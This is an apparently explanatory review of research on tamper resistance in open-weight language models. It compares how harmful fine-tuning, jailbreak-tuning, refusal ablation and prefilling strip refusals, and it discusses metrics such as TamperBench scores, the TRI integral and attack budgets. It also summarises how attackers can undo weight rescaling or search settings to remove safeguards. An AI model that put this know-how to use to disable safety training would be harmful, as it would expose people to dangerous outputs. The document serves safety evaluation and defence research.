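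That extra resistance offers little protection, because an attacker who knows about the rescaling can undo it in one quick pass over the weights. Rosati and colleagues therefore define robust resistance as the fewest training steps that any attack in a whole family needs, including attacks that prepare the weights first. They don't count the preparation itself, so a tester who wants to measure the total effort has to add it.

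Step counts also need a rule for models that never fail during the test. If the attack stops after 500 steps and the model is still above the threshold, the result is "more than 500", and averaging it in as 500 would understate the model's resistance. If the tester measures refusal only every 100 steps, the step at which the model failed is uncertain by up to 100.

### The area under the curve: TamperTest

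A step count records only when a model crosses a threshold. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) instead score the model throughout an attack. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is much more resistant than one that collapses at step 50, even if both end at the same level of safety. If safety drops from 0.9 to 0.3 at collapse, its average over 500 steps is 0.78 for the first model and 0.36 for the second. They also found that safety and capability did not decline steadily under attack and sometimes recovered temporarily, so a single measurement at the end can mislead.

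Their tamper resistance integral, or TRI, combines safety with capability:

TRI = (1/*T*) ∫ Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *T*

(The published formula lacks the division by *T*, but the published scores are all below 1, so they must be averages.) Safety is the share of WMDP-bio questions the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, three general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Because the two are multiplied at each moment, a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. A model that was perfectly safe but useless for half the attack, then perfectly capable but unsafe for the other half, would score 0, whereas multiplying its average safety by its average capability would give 0.25.

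Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps on each of four kinds of training data. They tested the models before fine-tuning and after every 100 steps, using the same 100 questions from each test.

| Rank | Model | Added defence | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3 Mini | None | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3, 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3, 8B | Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 0.321 |
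| 4 | Llama 3.2, 3B | None | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1, 8B | None | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3, 8B | Representation rerouting (RR) | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3, 4B | None | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3, 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2, 2B | None | 0.212 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2, 1B | None | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3, 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

Model size did not explain the ranking, since the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked above both the smaller and the larger Qwen models. The researchers suggest that Phi-3 may have ranked first because of its carefully made synthetic training data, but they did not test this.

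Besides TAR, two of the models have added defences. LAT trains a model while disturbing its internal activations, and RR scrambles a model's internal representations of hazardous material. The paper reports that LAT outperformed the undefended baseline, but only by 0.321 to 0.316. The baseline is also Llama 3.1, whereas the defended models derive from Llama 3. Changing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) for Llama 3.1 8B moved its score from 0.314 to 0.292, four times LAT's lead. With 100 questions per test, each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of up to 10 points. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of the models in third, fourth and fifth place is not established.

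TAR comes last with either of the two values the paper gives for it, 0.145 in the table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144. WMDP-bio questions have four options, so a model that guessed would get about a quarter of them right, for a safety score of 0.75. TAR got only 8% right, and its capability score was also below the level of guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. This fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that some of TAR's losses on MMLU-Pro came from ignoring the requested answer format.

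The main reason to be careful with this ranking is that the safety score measures ignorance of biology, so a model that knows little biology starts out with a high score even without a safeguard. Eight of the eleven models have no added defence, and their safety scores probably reflect how much biology they learned in training. If fine-tuning changed neither accuracy, a model with 50% on WMDP-bio and 70% on the general tests would score 0.35 and take second place, while a model with 90% on both would score 0.09 and come last. The score barely measures refusal, since the model only has to choose an answer to an exam question. Dahlgren and Muhamed designed the framework so that others can swap in different tests, and a version based on refusal would avoid this problem.

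The integral would still mix baseline refusal with resistance to tampering. Suppose one model's safety falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.3 during the attack, while another's stays at 0.6, and both have a steady capability of 0.6. Each has an average safety of 0.6 and a TRI of 0.36, even though the first was excellent at release and lost two thirds of its safety, while the second was mediocre and lost none. Any correlation between this score and baseline refusal would arise partly because the score already includes the baseline.

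### Utility limits and attack budgets

A model's resistance score depends on the *utility limit*, which is how much general ability a tampered model may lose and still count as successfully tampered. Without a limit, a search for the most harmful-looking answers can end in a broken model, as it did with Qwen3-8B in Hossain and colleagues' tests. When they relaxed their limit from a 10% loss of MMLU-Pro score to 20%, the worst attacks became more harmful, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

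The result also depends on what the limit caps. MMLU-Pro is a fair stand-in for general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on each of four other tests, covering conversation, instruction-following, mathematics and coding, also fell by at least that much in 79–89% of cases. Young instead capped how far an edit could shift the model's choice of first word on harmless prompts. That shift had almost no correlation with lost ability (−0.03), and the two largest losses came from edits within the cap.

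A limit on capability loss that is measured from the model's own starting ability misses any loss caused by the defense itself. The TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before anyone attacked it, so an attack that lowers the score only slightly further easily stays within a 10% limit. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* addresses this with a separate condition called stability, which requires the defended model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended one.

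The tester also has to look for good attack settings, because an attack that fails may simply have had the wrong ones. The paper recommends trying learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) from too low to teach the model anything to so high that they ruin it. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack. Formally, a model's resistance at budget *B* and utility limit *u* is

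*R*(*B*, *u*) = the lowest *p*₁ over all attacks that cost at most *B* and cost the model at most *u* of its ability

Adding an attack, a setting or a training step to the search can only lower this number or leave it unchanged. The reported score is therefore an upper bound on resistance, and scores from different search budgets are not comparable.

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the strength of the attack used to test it. Hossain and colleagues tuned the defence Booster for Qwen3-8B, then attacked it with fine-tuning limited to 64 steps and a small share of harmful examples. Booster cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned scored at least 0.82. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another defence, BECON. It held up against lighter harmful fine-tuning,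 but harmfulness rose under the most aggressive settings. The paper concludes that BECON slows such training but does not prevent it.

Young calls the refusal left after ablation a "budget-bound measure" for the same reason. The best of four 100-trial searches on Qwen3.8-27B left the model refusing 14.0% of harmful requests. A version that someone else had already published refused 1.4% and lost hardly any ability.

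Search results also vary with the random seed. When Young repeated ten searches with a different seed, the final refusal rate changed significantly every time, by a median of 9.4 points and once by 25.2. With that much noise, two models searched once each would have to differ by about 26 points for the gap to exceed twice its standard deviation. The tester should also use one set of requests to choose the best attack and another to measure its effect, as Young did, because the lowest of many noisy refusal rates is usually partly luck and reporting it directly would exaggerate the damage.

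The kind of tampering matters as much as the amount. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that worst-case tests cover everything a user could do to the weights. This includes fine-tuning, steering and model editing, as well as changes people make for ordinary reasons, such as pruning, compressing or merging models. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open problem which of these a standard test should include, and warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to build superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose. A worst-case score over several kinds of attack doesn't show how many of them worked, so Hossain and colleagues also report the average over malicious attacks as a rough sign of how much searching an attacker would need to do.

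### A minimal set of numbers

Reporting the two properties separately takes only a few numbers. The first four below come from giving the model the same requests before and after tampering and scoring the responses with the same judge, though the judge's error rates may differ between the two sets of responses.

| Report | Use |
|---|---|
| Number of requests refused both before and after, only before, only after, and never | Gives baseline refusal and the post-tampering level, and lets readers work out the change or the retention if they want it |
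| Steps needed to fall below a threshold common to all models, or "not reached" | Measures effort |
| General ability of the undefended model, the released model and the tampered model | Shows what the defence cost and whether the tampered model is still useful |
| Kinds of tampering, maximum data and steps, number of settings tried, and utility limit | States the budget behind every resistance figure |
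| Spread of results over repeated searches | Shows how large a difference between models has to be before it means anything |

Researchers should measure post-tampering refusal at two or more tampering budgets, including a small one and a large one, because a defence like Booster can look excellent at the small budget and useless at the large one. With these figures for enough models, they can plot baseline refusal against post-tampering refusal or against the number of steps to failure. The second plot should slope upward somewhat simply because models with higher baseline refusal start further from failure. Comparing models with similar baselines removes most of this effect.

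## Comparisons across released models

The most direct way to check whether baseline refusal predicts resistance is to tamper with downloadable models in the same way and see whether those that started safest also end safest. Two large comparisons from 2026 partly do this. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, which relies mostly on fine-tuning, and Young compared older and newer releases under refusal ablation. Strong fine-tuning brought undefended models of similar size to nearly the same level of safety, wherever they had started. Ablation left much larger differences between models, but their starting refusal rates predicted those differences poorly.

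### How TamperBench works

The version of TamperBench presented at the KDD conference in 2026 compares 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen have no added defence: eight Qwen3 models from Alibaba, six Llama 3 models from Meta and two models from Mistral. These sixteen form eight pairs. Each pair has a *base* model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, and a *post-trained* version, which the developer has also taught to follow instructions and usually to refuse some of them. The other five models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

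The benchmark includes nine kinds of tampering. Six are malicious fine-tuning, including one in French and three that train the model to comply when a request is framed in a particular way (*jailbreak-tuning*). Two are benign fine-tuning. The last disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights. Each fine-tuning attack used 1,350 training examples and at most 1,024 steps.

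Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, and excluded any that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. They did not search for good settings for the attack on internal representations, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. Its scores are therefore further from the worst case than those of the other attacks.

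The limit on lost ability is less strict than it sounds. An earlier version of the benchmark measured ability with only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 44% of them correctly, or about 62, so a tampered copy could answer six fewer correctly and still pass. If the questions are a random sample, a copy that had truly lost a fifth of its ability would pass about one time in seven. With 40 trials per attack, some damaged models may well have passed, which would make tampering look a little more effective than it was.

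### Different starts, similar ends

After tampering, the six undefended models of seven to eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on StrongREJECT. Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 0.64 to the top of that range, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is much more cautious as released, reached 0.88. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports that harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct 14.7% of the time before tampering and 72.5% of the time, on average, after five fine-tuning attacks. Hossain and colleagues later ran the same five attacks on the model and got an average StrongREJECT score of 0.76. HarmBench and StrongREJECT use different scales, so the difference between their figures isn't meaningful, but both put the tampered Llama model close to a tampered Mistral model.

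A small manual check gave similar results. The researchers read ten answers from each of several models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused three requests before and none after, while Mistral-7B-Instruct refused none before and one after. Ten answers are too few to estimate a refusal rate. Llama may also refuse more than three in ten requests in normal use, because two of its answers before fine-tuning began by continuing the user's text, which chat models tend to do when the formatting they expect is missing.

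Llama's refusals make it the better choice of these two models when neither has been modified, but after the worst attack the choice would make almost no difference.

Chance may explain much of the small gap that remains among the six models. A tampered model of this size refuses roughly one request in ten and answers most of the others fully, so its scores on single requests have a standard deviation of about 0.3. On a test of 300 requests, its average score would have a standard error of about 0.017. Six identical models would typically show a gap of about 0.04 between the highest and lowest averages, which is as large as the observed gap. The expected gap is probably somewhat smaller, because all the models answered the same requests.

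Across the two versions of TamperBench, the differences between models shrink as attacks get stronger. The earlier version used 64 examples for direct harmful fine-tuning, and only 2% of its jailbreak-tuning examples were harmful. The later version used 1,350 examples, all harmful, and allowed longer training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that tampered models still refused, averaged over the malicious attacks.

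| Model | Earlier, weaker attacks | Later, stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 19% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 15% |

The four models with eight billion parameters were up to 7 points apart under the earlier attacks and 1 point apart under the later ones. The later results leave almost no difference to explain, though a researcher with only the earlier results could reasonably have looked for a cause in the models themselves. The smaller post-trained Qwen model still refused noticeably more than the rest, so convergence is not complete.

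Models also differ more under mild tampering. In the earlier version, Qwen3-8B had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.34 after benign fine-tuning, while versions of Llama-3-8B ranged from 0.41 to 0.62. This difference is more useful than the worst-case scores to a company that wants to adapt a model to its own work without weakening the model's refusals. The difference doesn't show whether baseline refusal predicts resistance to tampering, since Qwen3-8B may have lost less of its refusal behavior during fine-tuning or may have started with a lower score.

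Models with similar final scores can still differ in how hard they were to tamper with, because a worst-case score does not show how many steps the attack took. The average over malicious attacks gives a rough measure of effort. In the earlier version, this average ranged from 0.70 for Llama-3-8B-Base to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B-Base among the four undefended eight-billion-parameter models, with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in between.

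### Models before and after post-training

Pairs of base and post-trained models allow a closer comparison because they share an architecture and pretraining text, but only the post-trained model has had the developer's refusal training. If that training built resistance, the post-trained model should be safer after tampering. This was true in the Qwen3 family, but in Llama 3 the base models were safer. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores after malicious tampering in the earlier version of the benchmark, as rated by a small model trained for the purpose.

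| Pair | Base | Post-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.55 | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.65 | 0.32 | −0.33 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.73 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.70 | 0.57 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.58 | 0.68 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.66 | 0.79 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.07 |

The choice of judge affects comparisons between families but not the direction of the difference within each family. When GPT-4o mini rated the answers instead, Qwen3-8B scored 0.74 and its base model 0.83, while both 8B Llama models kept their scores from the table. Qwen3-8B was 0.20 safer than Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one judge and 0.03 safer with the other.

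To explain the pattern, Hossain and colleagues looked separately at how often the models refused and how specific and convincing their answers were when they did not. In the later version of the benchmark, the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B both refused 10% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, but the post-trained version gave slightly more detailed and convincing answers. The researchers suggest that post-training had made the Llama models better at following instructions, and that they kept this skill after losing their refusals. The smallest post-trained Llama model refused less often than its base model (12% against 20%).

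After tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base model had the same refusal rate, 10%, although Meta had trained only the Instruct model to refuse. This is fairly strong evidence against a simple link between the amount of refusal training and resistance to tampering. However, a base model can also fail to answer for reasons unrelated to safety, so some of its 10% may only look like refusals. The Instruct model's refusal training may therefore have left a small effect that these rates don't show.

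Hossain and colleagues attribute the benefit of post-training in Qwen3 partly to refusals and partly to worse answers. Under the stronger attacks, Qwen3-4B refused 15% of harmful requests, compared with 9% for its base model. Between the 8B models, the gap in refusals was only 1 percentage point, and most of the post-trained model's advantage came from vaguer and less convincing answers. Some of the benefit may reflect incoherence rather than safety. When the researchers read ten answers from the untampered, post-trained Qwen3-4B, five were refusals and five were incoherent. A model that often produces nonsense in this test will get low harmfulness scores both before and after tampering.

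Weak models generally look safer than they are. Under the stronger attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The small model refused slightly more often (12% against 10%), but it scored lower mostly because it wrote worse answers. Poor answers also lower scores from before tampering. Mistral-7B-Base started at about 0.3, well below the 0.64 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, but not because it was more careful. Four of the ten answers that the researchers read from it were incoherent.

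A correlation between starting and final scores across all sixteen undefended models would be hard to interpret. The base models would count as safe at the start because they answer badly, and several would then appear to lose a lot of safety when fine-tuning taught them to answer properly. Refusal rates for the eight post-trained models would be a better test, although eight models from three developers is still a very small sample.

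### Older and newer releases under refusal ablation

Tampering that takes less effort can produce much larger differences between models' compliance rates. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, covers three open-weight models with safeguards, each of which complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests before the attacks. Refusal ablation and *prefilling*, in which the user writes the opening of the model's answer, raised compliance to between 16% and 96%. Low starting rates therefore did not guarantee similar rates after the attacks. But the range combines results from different models, different attacks and three sets of requests. Prefilling is also closer to a jailbreak, since it changes neither weights nor activations.

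Young's study makes it easier to compare models because it used the same test requests, number of search trials and rule for choosing the best edit for every model. It compares five newer releases with older ones from the same family: Qwen3.8-27B with Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.5-4B with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-4-31B with Gemma-2-27B, Olmo-3.1-32B with OLMo-2-32B, and Mistral-Small-3.2 with Mistral-Small-2409.

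Most ablation is direction-based, meaning that it finds and removes a pattern of activity associated with refusing. The developer of a different method, which adjusts parts of the network by optimisation, had reported that direction-based ablation often fails on the latest models. Young wanted to test this claim and predicted that the newer model of each pair would keep more refusals under every method.

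After direction-based ablation, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older one's, depending on the pair. After the optimised method, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. The optimised method lost less effectiveness on the newer model than direction-based ablation did in the Gemma and OLMo pairs, but more in the Qwen pair. Each of these comparisons between methods uses only one run of the optimised method per model.

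Much of this variation could be noise. The 972 requests are enough to measure one edited model's refusal rate fairly precisely, but repeating the search can produce a quite different edited model. Young estimated how much results varied between searches from a limited number of repeats, and tried two ways of allowing for it. The only change from an older to a newer release that clearly exceeded the noise under both methods was the OLMo pair's increase in resistance to direction-based ablation. Young's estimates of how much of the variation between pairs was real ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the scale and the noise model.

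### Allowing for the starting rate

A newer model may keep more refusals after ablation simply because it had more to begin with. Young therefore also compared the gap between the two models after ablation with the gap that already existed between the originals:

adjusted gap = (newer − older, after ablation) − (newer − older, before ablation)

A positive result means the newer model lost fewer percentage points than the older one. Young added this comparison after stating the original prediction and treats it as exploratory. Two of the ablation results described earlier show how much the adjustment can matter. The last two columns give the refusal rate after ablation divided by the rate before, and refusal retention can be no higher than this ratio.

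| Pair | Gap before | Gap after | Adjusted gap | Refusal left, older model | Refusal left, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.1 | −3.0 | 5% | 16% |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.9 | +61.4 | +60.5 | 4% | 77% |

The gaps are in percentage points, and each row describes one version of ablation. The OLMo gap here is larger than the maximum of 37 points given above because that figure is an average over several versions, and averaging gives smaller differences.

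Subtracting the baseline reverses the comparison between the two Qwen models. After ablation, the newer model's refusal rate was 10 points higher than the older one's, but it had started 13 points higher, so it fell by 3 points more. The newer model still kept about three times as large a share of its starting rate. Whether Qwen's refusals have become harder to remove therefore depends on the measure, and neither the 10-point gap nor the 3-point gap is large compared with the differences between repeated searches.

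Adjustment hardly changes the OLMo result because the two models started less than a point apart. They are the clearest example in either study of models with similar baseline refusal but very different resistance, at least to one kind of ablation with one budget.

In the Gemma pair, the newer model kept more refusals than the older one under direction-based ablation, but only because of requests for malicious code, which came from a set that Young had compiled. On the four public test sets, it kept fewer. The unmodified models had differed in the same way on both kinds of request, which is slight evidence that baseline refusal predicts refusal after tampering. One pair of models can't establish a general pattern, though, and biases in WildGuard, the automatic judge that Young used both before and after ablation, may have contributed to the match.

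Some apparent resistance comes from edits that didn't work. One direction-based edit of Gemma-4-31B left the model refusing more than before. An attacker would discard that edit and try another, so averaging over edits makes a model look safer than it is in the worst case. More searching can also change which of two models appears more resistant. A third-party version of Qwen3.8-27B had 1.4% of refusals left, compared with 3.9% for the older Qwen model after one of Young's standard searches. More searching might also have reduced the older model's refusals further, so the two could end up close together, much as models do in TamperBench.

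### What varies along with refusal

Released models differ in many ways besides how often they refuse. Their developers chose different architectures, training texts, safety rules and post-training methods, and usually published too little detail for anyone to separate the effects of these choices. The models also vary in size. In one of Young's pairs, the older model has seven billion parameters and the newer one has four billion.

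These differences can make baseline refusal and resistance correlate even when neither affects the other. Suppose developers with larger budgets do more refusal training and also build more capable models. After tampering removes the refusals, the more capable models will give more useful answers to harmful requests and score higher for harm. Baseline refusal would then seem to predict fragility, even if refusal training had no effect on how easy the refusals were to remove. The opposite correlation could arise if the same developers happened to use an architecture that is harder to edit.

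Architecture may explain some of the differences in how well models resist refusal ablation. Young notes that some designs rescale a layer's output after the edited weights have acted on it, which restores part of the removed signal. Later layers can also partly compensate for changes to earlier ones. A model with either property could keep more refusals after ablation without having better safety training. Young did not measure how much later layers compensated for the edits in the models studied. Young also cites a comparison of 24 open models under one direction-based procedure, in which size did not explain how vulnerable they were. Architecture and the method of safety training were the best predictors, but their effects are hard to separate because each developer tends to use its own combination of the two.

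Models from one developer also share much of their training, so they are not independent tests. TamperBench's sixteen undefended models come from three developers. If baseline refusal and resistance depended only on the developer, the study would in effect contain three observations, and three developers would rank in the same order on both properties by chance one time in six. Adding more sizes of Qwen would make Qwen's averages more precise but would provide no information about other developers.

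It is also unclear whether the convergence extends to the most capable open-weight models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, an announcement of TamperBench, calls the models "leading", but the 21 in the main comparison have at most eight billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models are many times that size. Young's models reach 32 billion, and the OLMo pair shows that models of that size can differ greatly under ablation. The developer changed so much between the two OLMo releases that we can't tell from this pair which change made the newer one harder to edit.

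## Experiments that vary the safety training of one model

To separate the effect of safety training from other differences between models, researchers can give copies of one base model different safety training and then tamper with every copy in the same way. The test is cleanest when the copies refuse harmful requests equally often before tampering. If their refusal rates differ afterward by more than chance, the cause must be something the initial rates did not capture. If the initial rates differ, the experiment shows whether copies that refuse more often before tampering also refuse more often afterward when architecture, pretraining and developer are the same.

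### Equal starts from different safety data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, which Hsiung, Pang and colleagues posted in June 2025 and presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, includes both kinds of test. They trained copies of the base version of Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, using 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with up to 7,774 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful prompt with the answer from Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, typically a refusal. Some copies learned from all the safety examples, some from 5,000 or 1,000 of them, and one from none.

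One of the smaller sets held the safety examples most similar to the data planned for later fine-tuning, another held the least similar, and a third was a random sample. The researchers judged similarity by comparing a model's internal representations of the two kinds of data. The table shows harmfulness for Llama-2-7B, measured as the percentage of its answers to a public set of harmful requests that an automatic judge labelled unsafe. Alpaca is the collection of everyday instructions that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, and SAMSum consists of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.

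| Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum | After 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 | 75.3 |
| 1,000, high similarity | 21.7 | 48.3 | 55.0 | 76.7 |
| 1,000, random | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 | 76.3 |
| 1,000, low similarity | 21.3 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 76.3 |
| 5,000, high similarity | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 | 67.0 |
| 5,000, random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
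| 5,000, low similarity | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 | 69.7 |
| All 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 64.0 |

With 5,000 safety examples, the three versions differed in harmfulness by at most a third of a point before fine-tuning. The high-similarity version was 5 points more harmful than the low-similarity one after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and 3.3 points more harmful after SAMSum. The random version fell between the two both times, as the researchers had predicted.

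Neither gap is convincing on its own. The paper does not give the number of test requests, but every score for this model is a multiple of 1/300, which suggests 300. A 5-point gap would then have a standard error of about 4 points. The error is smaller if both versions tend to fail on the same requests, but their results would have to correlate at about 0.6 or more for the gap to be statistically significant. Training adds more noise, and the paper gives no error bars. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 9 points. In the table, the random version with 1,000 safety examples ended 8 points worse than the high-similarity version after fine-tuning on Alpaca, the reverse of the expected order.

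The evidence for a real effect is much stronger when all the results are taken together. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-2-13B, two Gemma-2 models and a small Qwen-3 model. Their tables allow 36 comparisons between a high-similarity and a low-similarity version, not counting runs with extra defences. The high-similarity version ended more harmful in 35 of them, by 5.8 points on average. It had often started more harmful too, but this does not explain the pattern, because in the 16 comparisons where the starting scores were within 2 points of each other, it still ended more harmful 15 times, by 5.5 points on average.

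The paper's headline figure, a reduction in harmfulness of up to 10.33 points, is weaker evidence than this. It comes from Llama-2-13B after fine-tuning on SAMSum, where the high-similarity version ended at 80.3% and the low-similarity one at 70.0%. They started at 16.7% and 10.3%, so more than half of the gap existed before fine-tuning. Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 safety examples provides better evidence. Its two versions started at 41.7% and 39.7% and ended at 88.3% and 68.3% after SAMSum. However, both versions already answered about two in five harmful requests before fine-tuning, so they had little safeguard to lose.

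Each high-similarity or low-similarity starting score is an average over four models, because the researchers chose separate safety data for each later task. Individual pairs of models may have started further apart than these averages suggest.

Models with equal baselines can therefore differ in resistance, although the difference here is small compared with the 30 to 40 points that all the versions with 5,000 safety examples lost to benign fine-tuning. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data similar to the safety examples activates the same internal pathways, so training on it overwrites the weights that matter for refusal, but they did not examine the weights to test this. The low-similarity sets also covered a broader range of similarity scores, so greater variety could partly explain the difference.

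If similarity is the cause, a model's resistance depends partly on what someone trains it on next. The same safety examples can protect a model better when it is fine-tuned to summarise chats than when it is fine-tuned to write lists. Resistance therefore couldn't be fully predicted from a score taken before fine-tuning unless that score took the new data into account. Hsiung and colleagues propose that companies selling fine-tuning compare a customer's data with the safety data of several models and pick the model whose safety data is least similar. If the safety data were public, an attacker with open weights could look for the closest match instead.

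### More safety examples

The amount of safety data made a larger difference than its similarity to the later fine-tuning data. Llama-2-7B trained with all 7,774 safety examples was 3.3% harmful before fine-tuning on Alpaca and 32.3% harmful afterward, while the version without safety data ended at 55.3%. Results after fine-tuning on SAMSum were similar. For benign fine-tuning of this model, then, lower harmfulness beforehand was associated with lower harmfulness afterward.

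The relationship is far from linear, though. In the random versions, the first 1,000 safety examples cut starting harmfulness by 42 points but left the model no safer after fine-tuning on Alpaca than if it had never seen them. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 examples lowered harmfulness by 15 points both before and after fine-tuning. The remaining 2,774 examples lowered it by only 3 points before and 9 points after. Much of the extra resistance therefore came when starting harmfulness had almost stopped falling, as in the refusal ablation experiment in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*.

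The baseline is therefore less useful for comparing models that already look safe. If the test had 300 requests, scores of 6.7% and 3.3% correspond to 20 and 10 unsafe answers. That difference is just short of statistically significant, yet the two versions ended 9 percentage points apart after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 7 points apart after fine-tuning on SAMSum.

*LoX* (2025) found a similar benefit from more data with a different training method. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B for safety with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. Models trained on more preference data kept more of their safety.

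### Benign and harmful fine-tuning as tests

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, every version of Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness rate between 64% and 77%. The version with the full safety set had been 60 points less harmful than the version without any safety data, and the fine-tuning reduced that gap to 11 points, about three standard errors.

The next table shows how much of this advantage remained in each of the five models. Each figure is the harmfulness of the version without safety data minus that of the version with the full set, in percentage points. The list examples are 100 ordinary requests for lists, such as tips for staying healthy.

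| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum | After list examples | After harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B | 60.0 | 23.0 | 26.0 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama-2, 13B | 62.0 | 11.7 | 31.7 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2, 2B | 49.7 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | −1.3 |
| Gemma-2, 9B | 53.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 | 13.3 | −3.3 |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B | 57.0 | 4.7 | 17.7 | 0.0 | −1.7 |

On average, the advantage from safety training was 56 points before tampering, 13 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, 22 after SAMSum and 3 after harmful examples. In three of the five models, harmful fine-tuning eliminated the advantage entirely. A researcher who tested only with SAMSum could reasonably conclude that baseline harmfulness predicts harmfulness after tampering, but harmful fine-tuning leaves little difference to predict.

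The likely reason is that chat summaries don't reward a model for answering harmful requests, so training on them weakens refusal only as a side effect, and a model that starts with more refusal may have some left at the end. Harmful examples reward compliance directly. Refusal also fell quickly when Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned the versions with 1,000 safety examples on harmful data. Harmfulness rose from about 21% to between 70% and 73% in the first five training steps, so any difference in how long the versions kept refusing was too short for this test to measure.

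The content of training data is an imperfect guide to how much it damages a model's safety. Hsiung and colleagues classify the harmless list examples as a harmful task because training on them left models about as unsafe as training on harmful answers did. Llama-2-7B ended between 70% and 79% harmful. A test with one mild benign dataset may therefore give false reassurance, even to someone who isn't worried about attackers.

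Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data works well when that data is benign but mostly fails when it is harmful. When the researchers added a small share of safety examples to SAMSum, the three versions with 5,000 original safety examples ended between 2% and 4% harmful, compared with 36% to 39% without the addition. Adding safety examples to the harmful data still left these versions between 41% and 47% harmful. An attacker who controls the training would also leave the safety examples out.

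Baseline refusal may be somewhat useful to a hospital or bank adapting a model to its own data. It is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish weights, because the developer has to assume that someone will train the model on harmful examples.

### Can more safety training backfire?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports experiments in which Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers were safer before the unsafe training but less safe after it. Most of the decline came early, after which safety levelled off. The paper calls this *rebound*, and found it stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

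Its explanation starts from the sizes of the datasets. When further training disturbs a model, the theory predicts that

change in how well the model fits a dataset ∝ 1 / size of that dataset

Pretraining text vastly outnumbers safety examples, so the model loses its safety behavior first. The paper compares the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the safety data to a weak one, joined end to end. But the same rule implies that safety behavior should be harder to remove when the safety set is larger, which is the opposite of rebound. Explaining rebound also requires the idea that deeper safety training moves a model further from its pretrained state and so creates a stronger pull back toward it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) states this idea more explicitly. The theory doesn't predict which effect should be larger.

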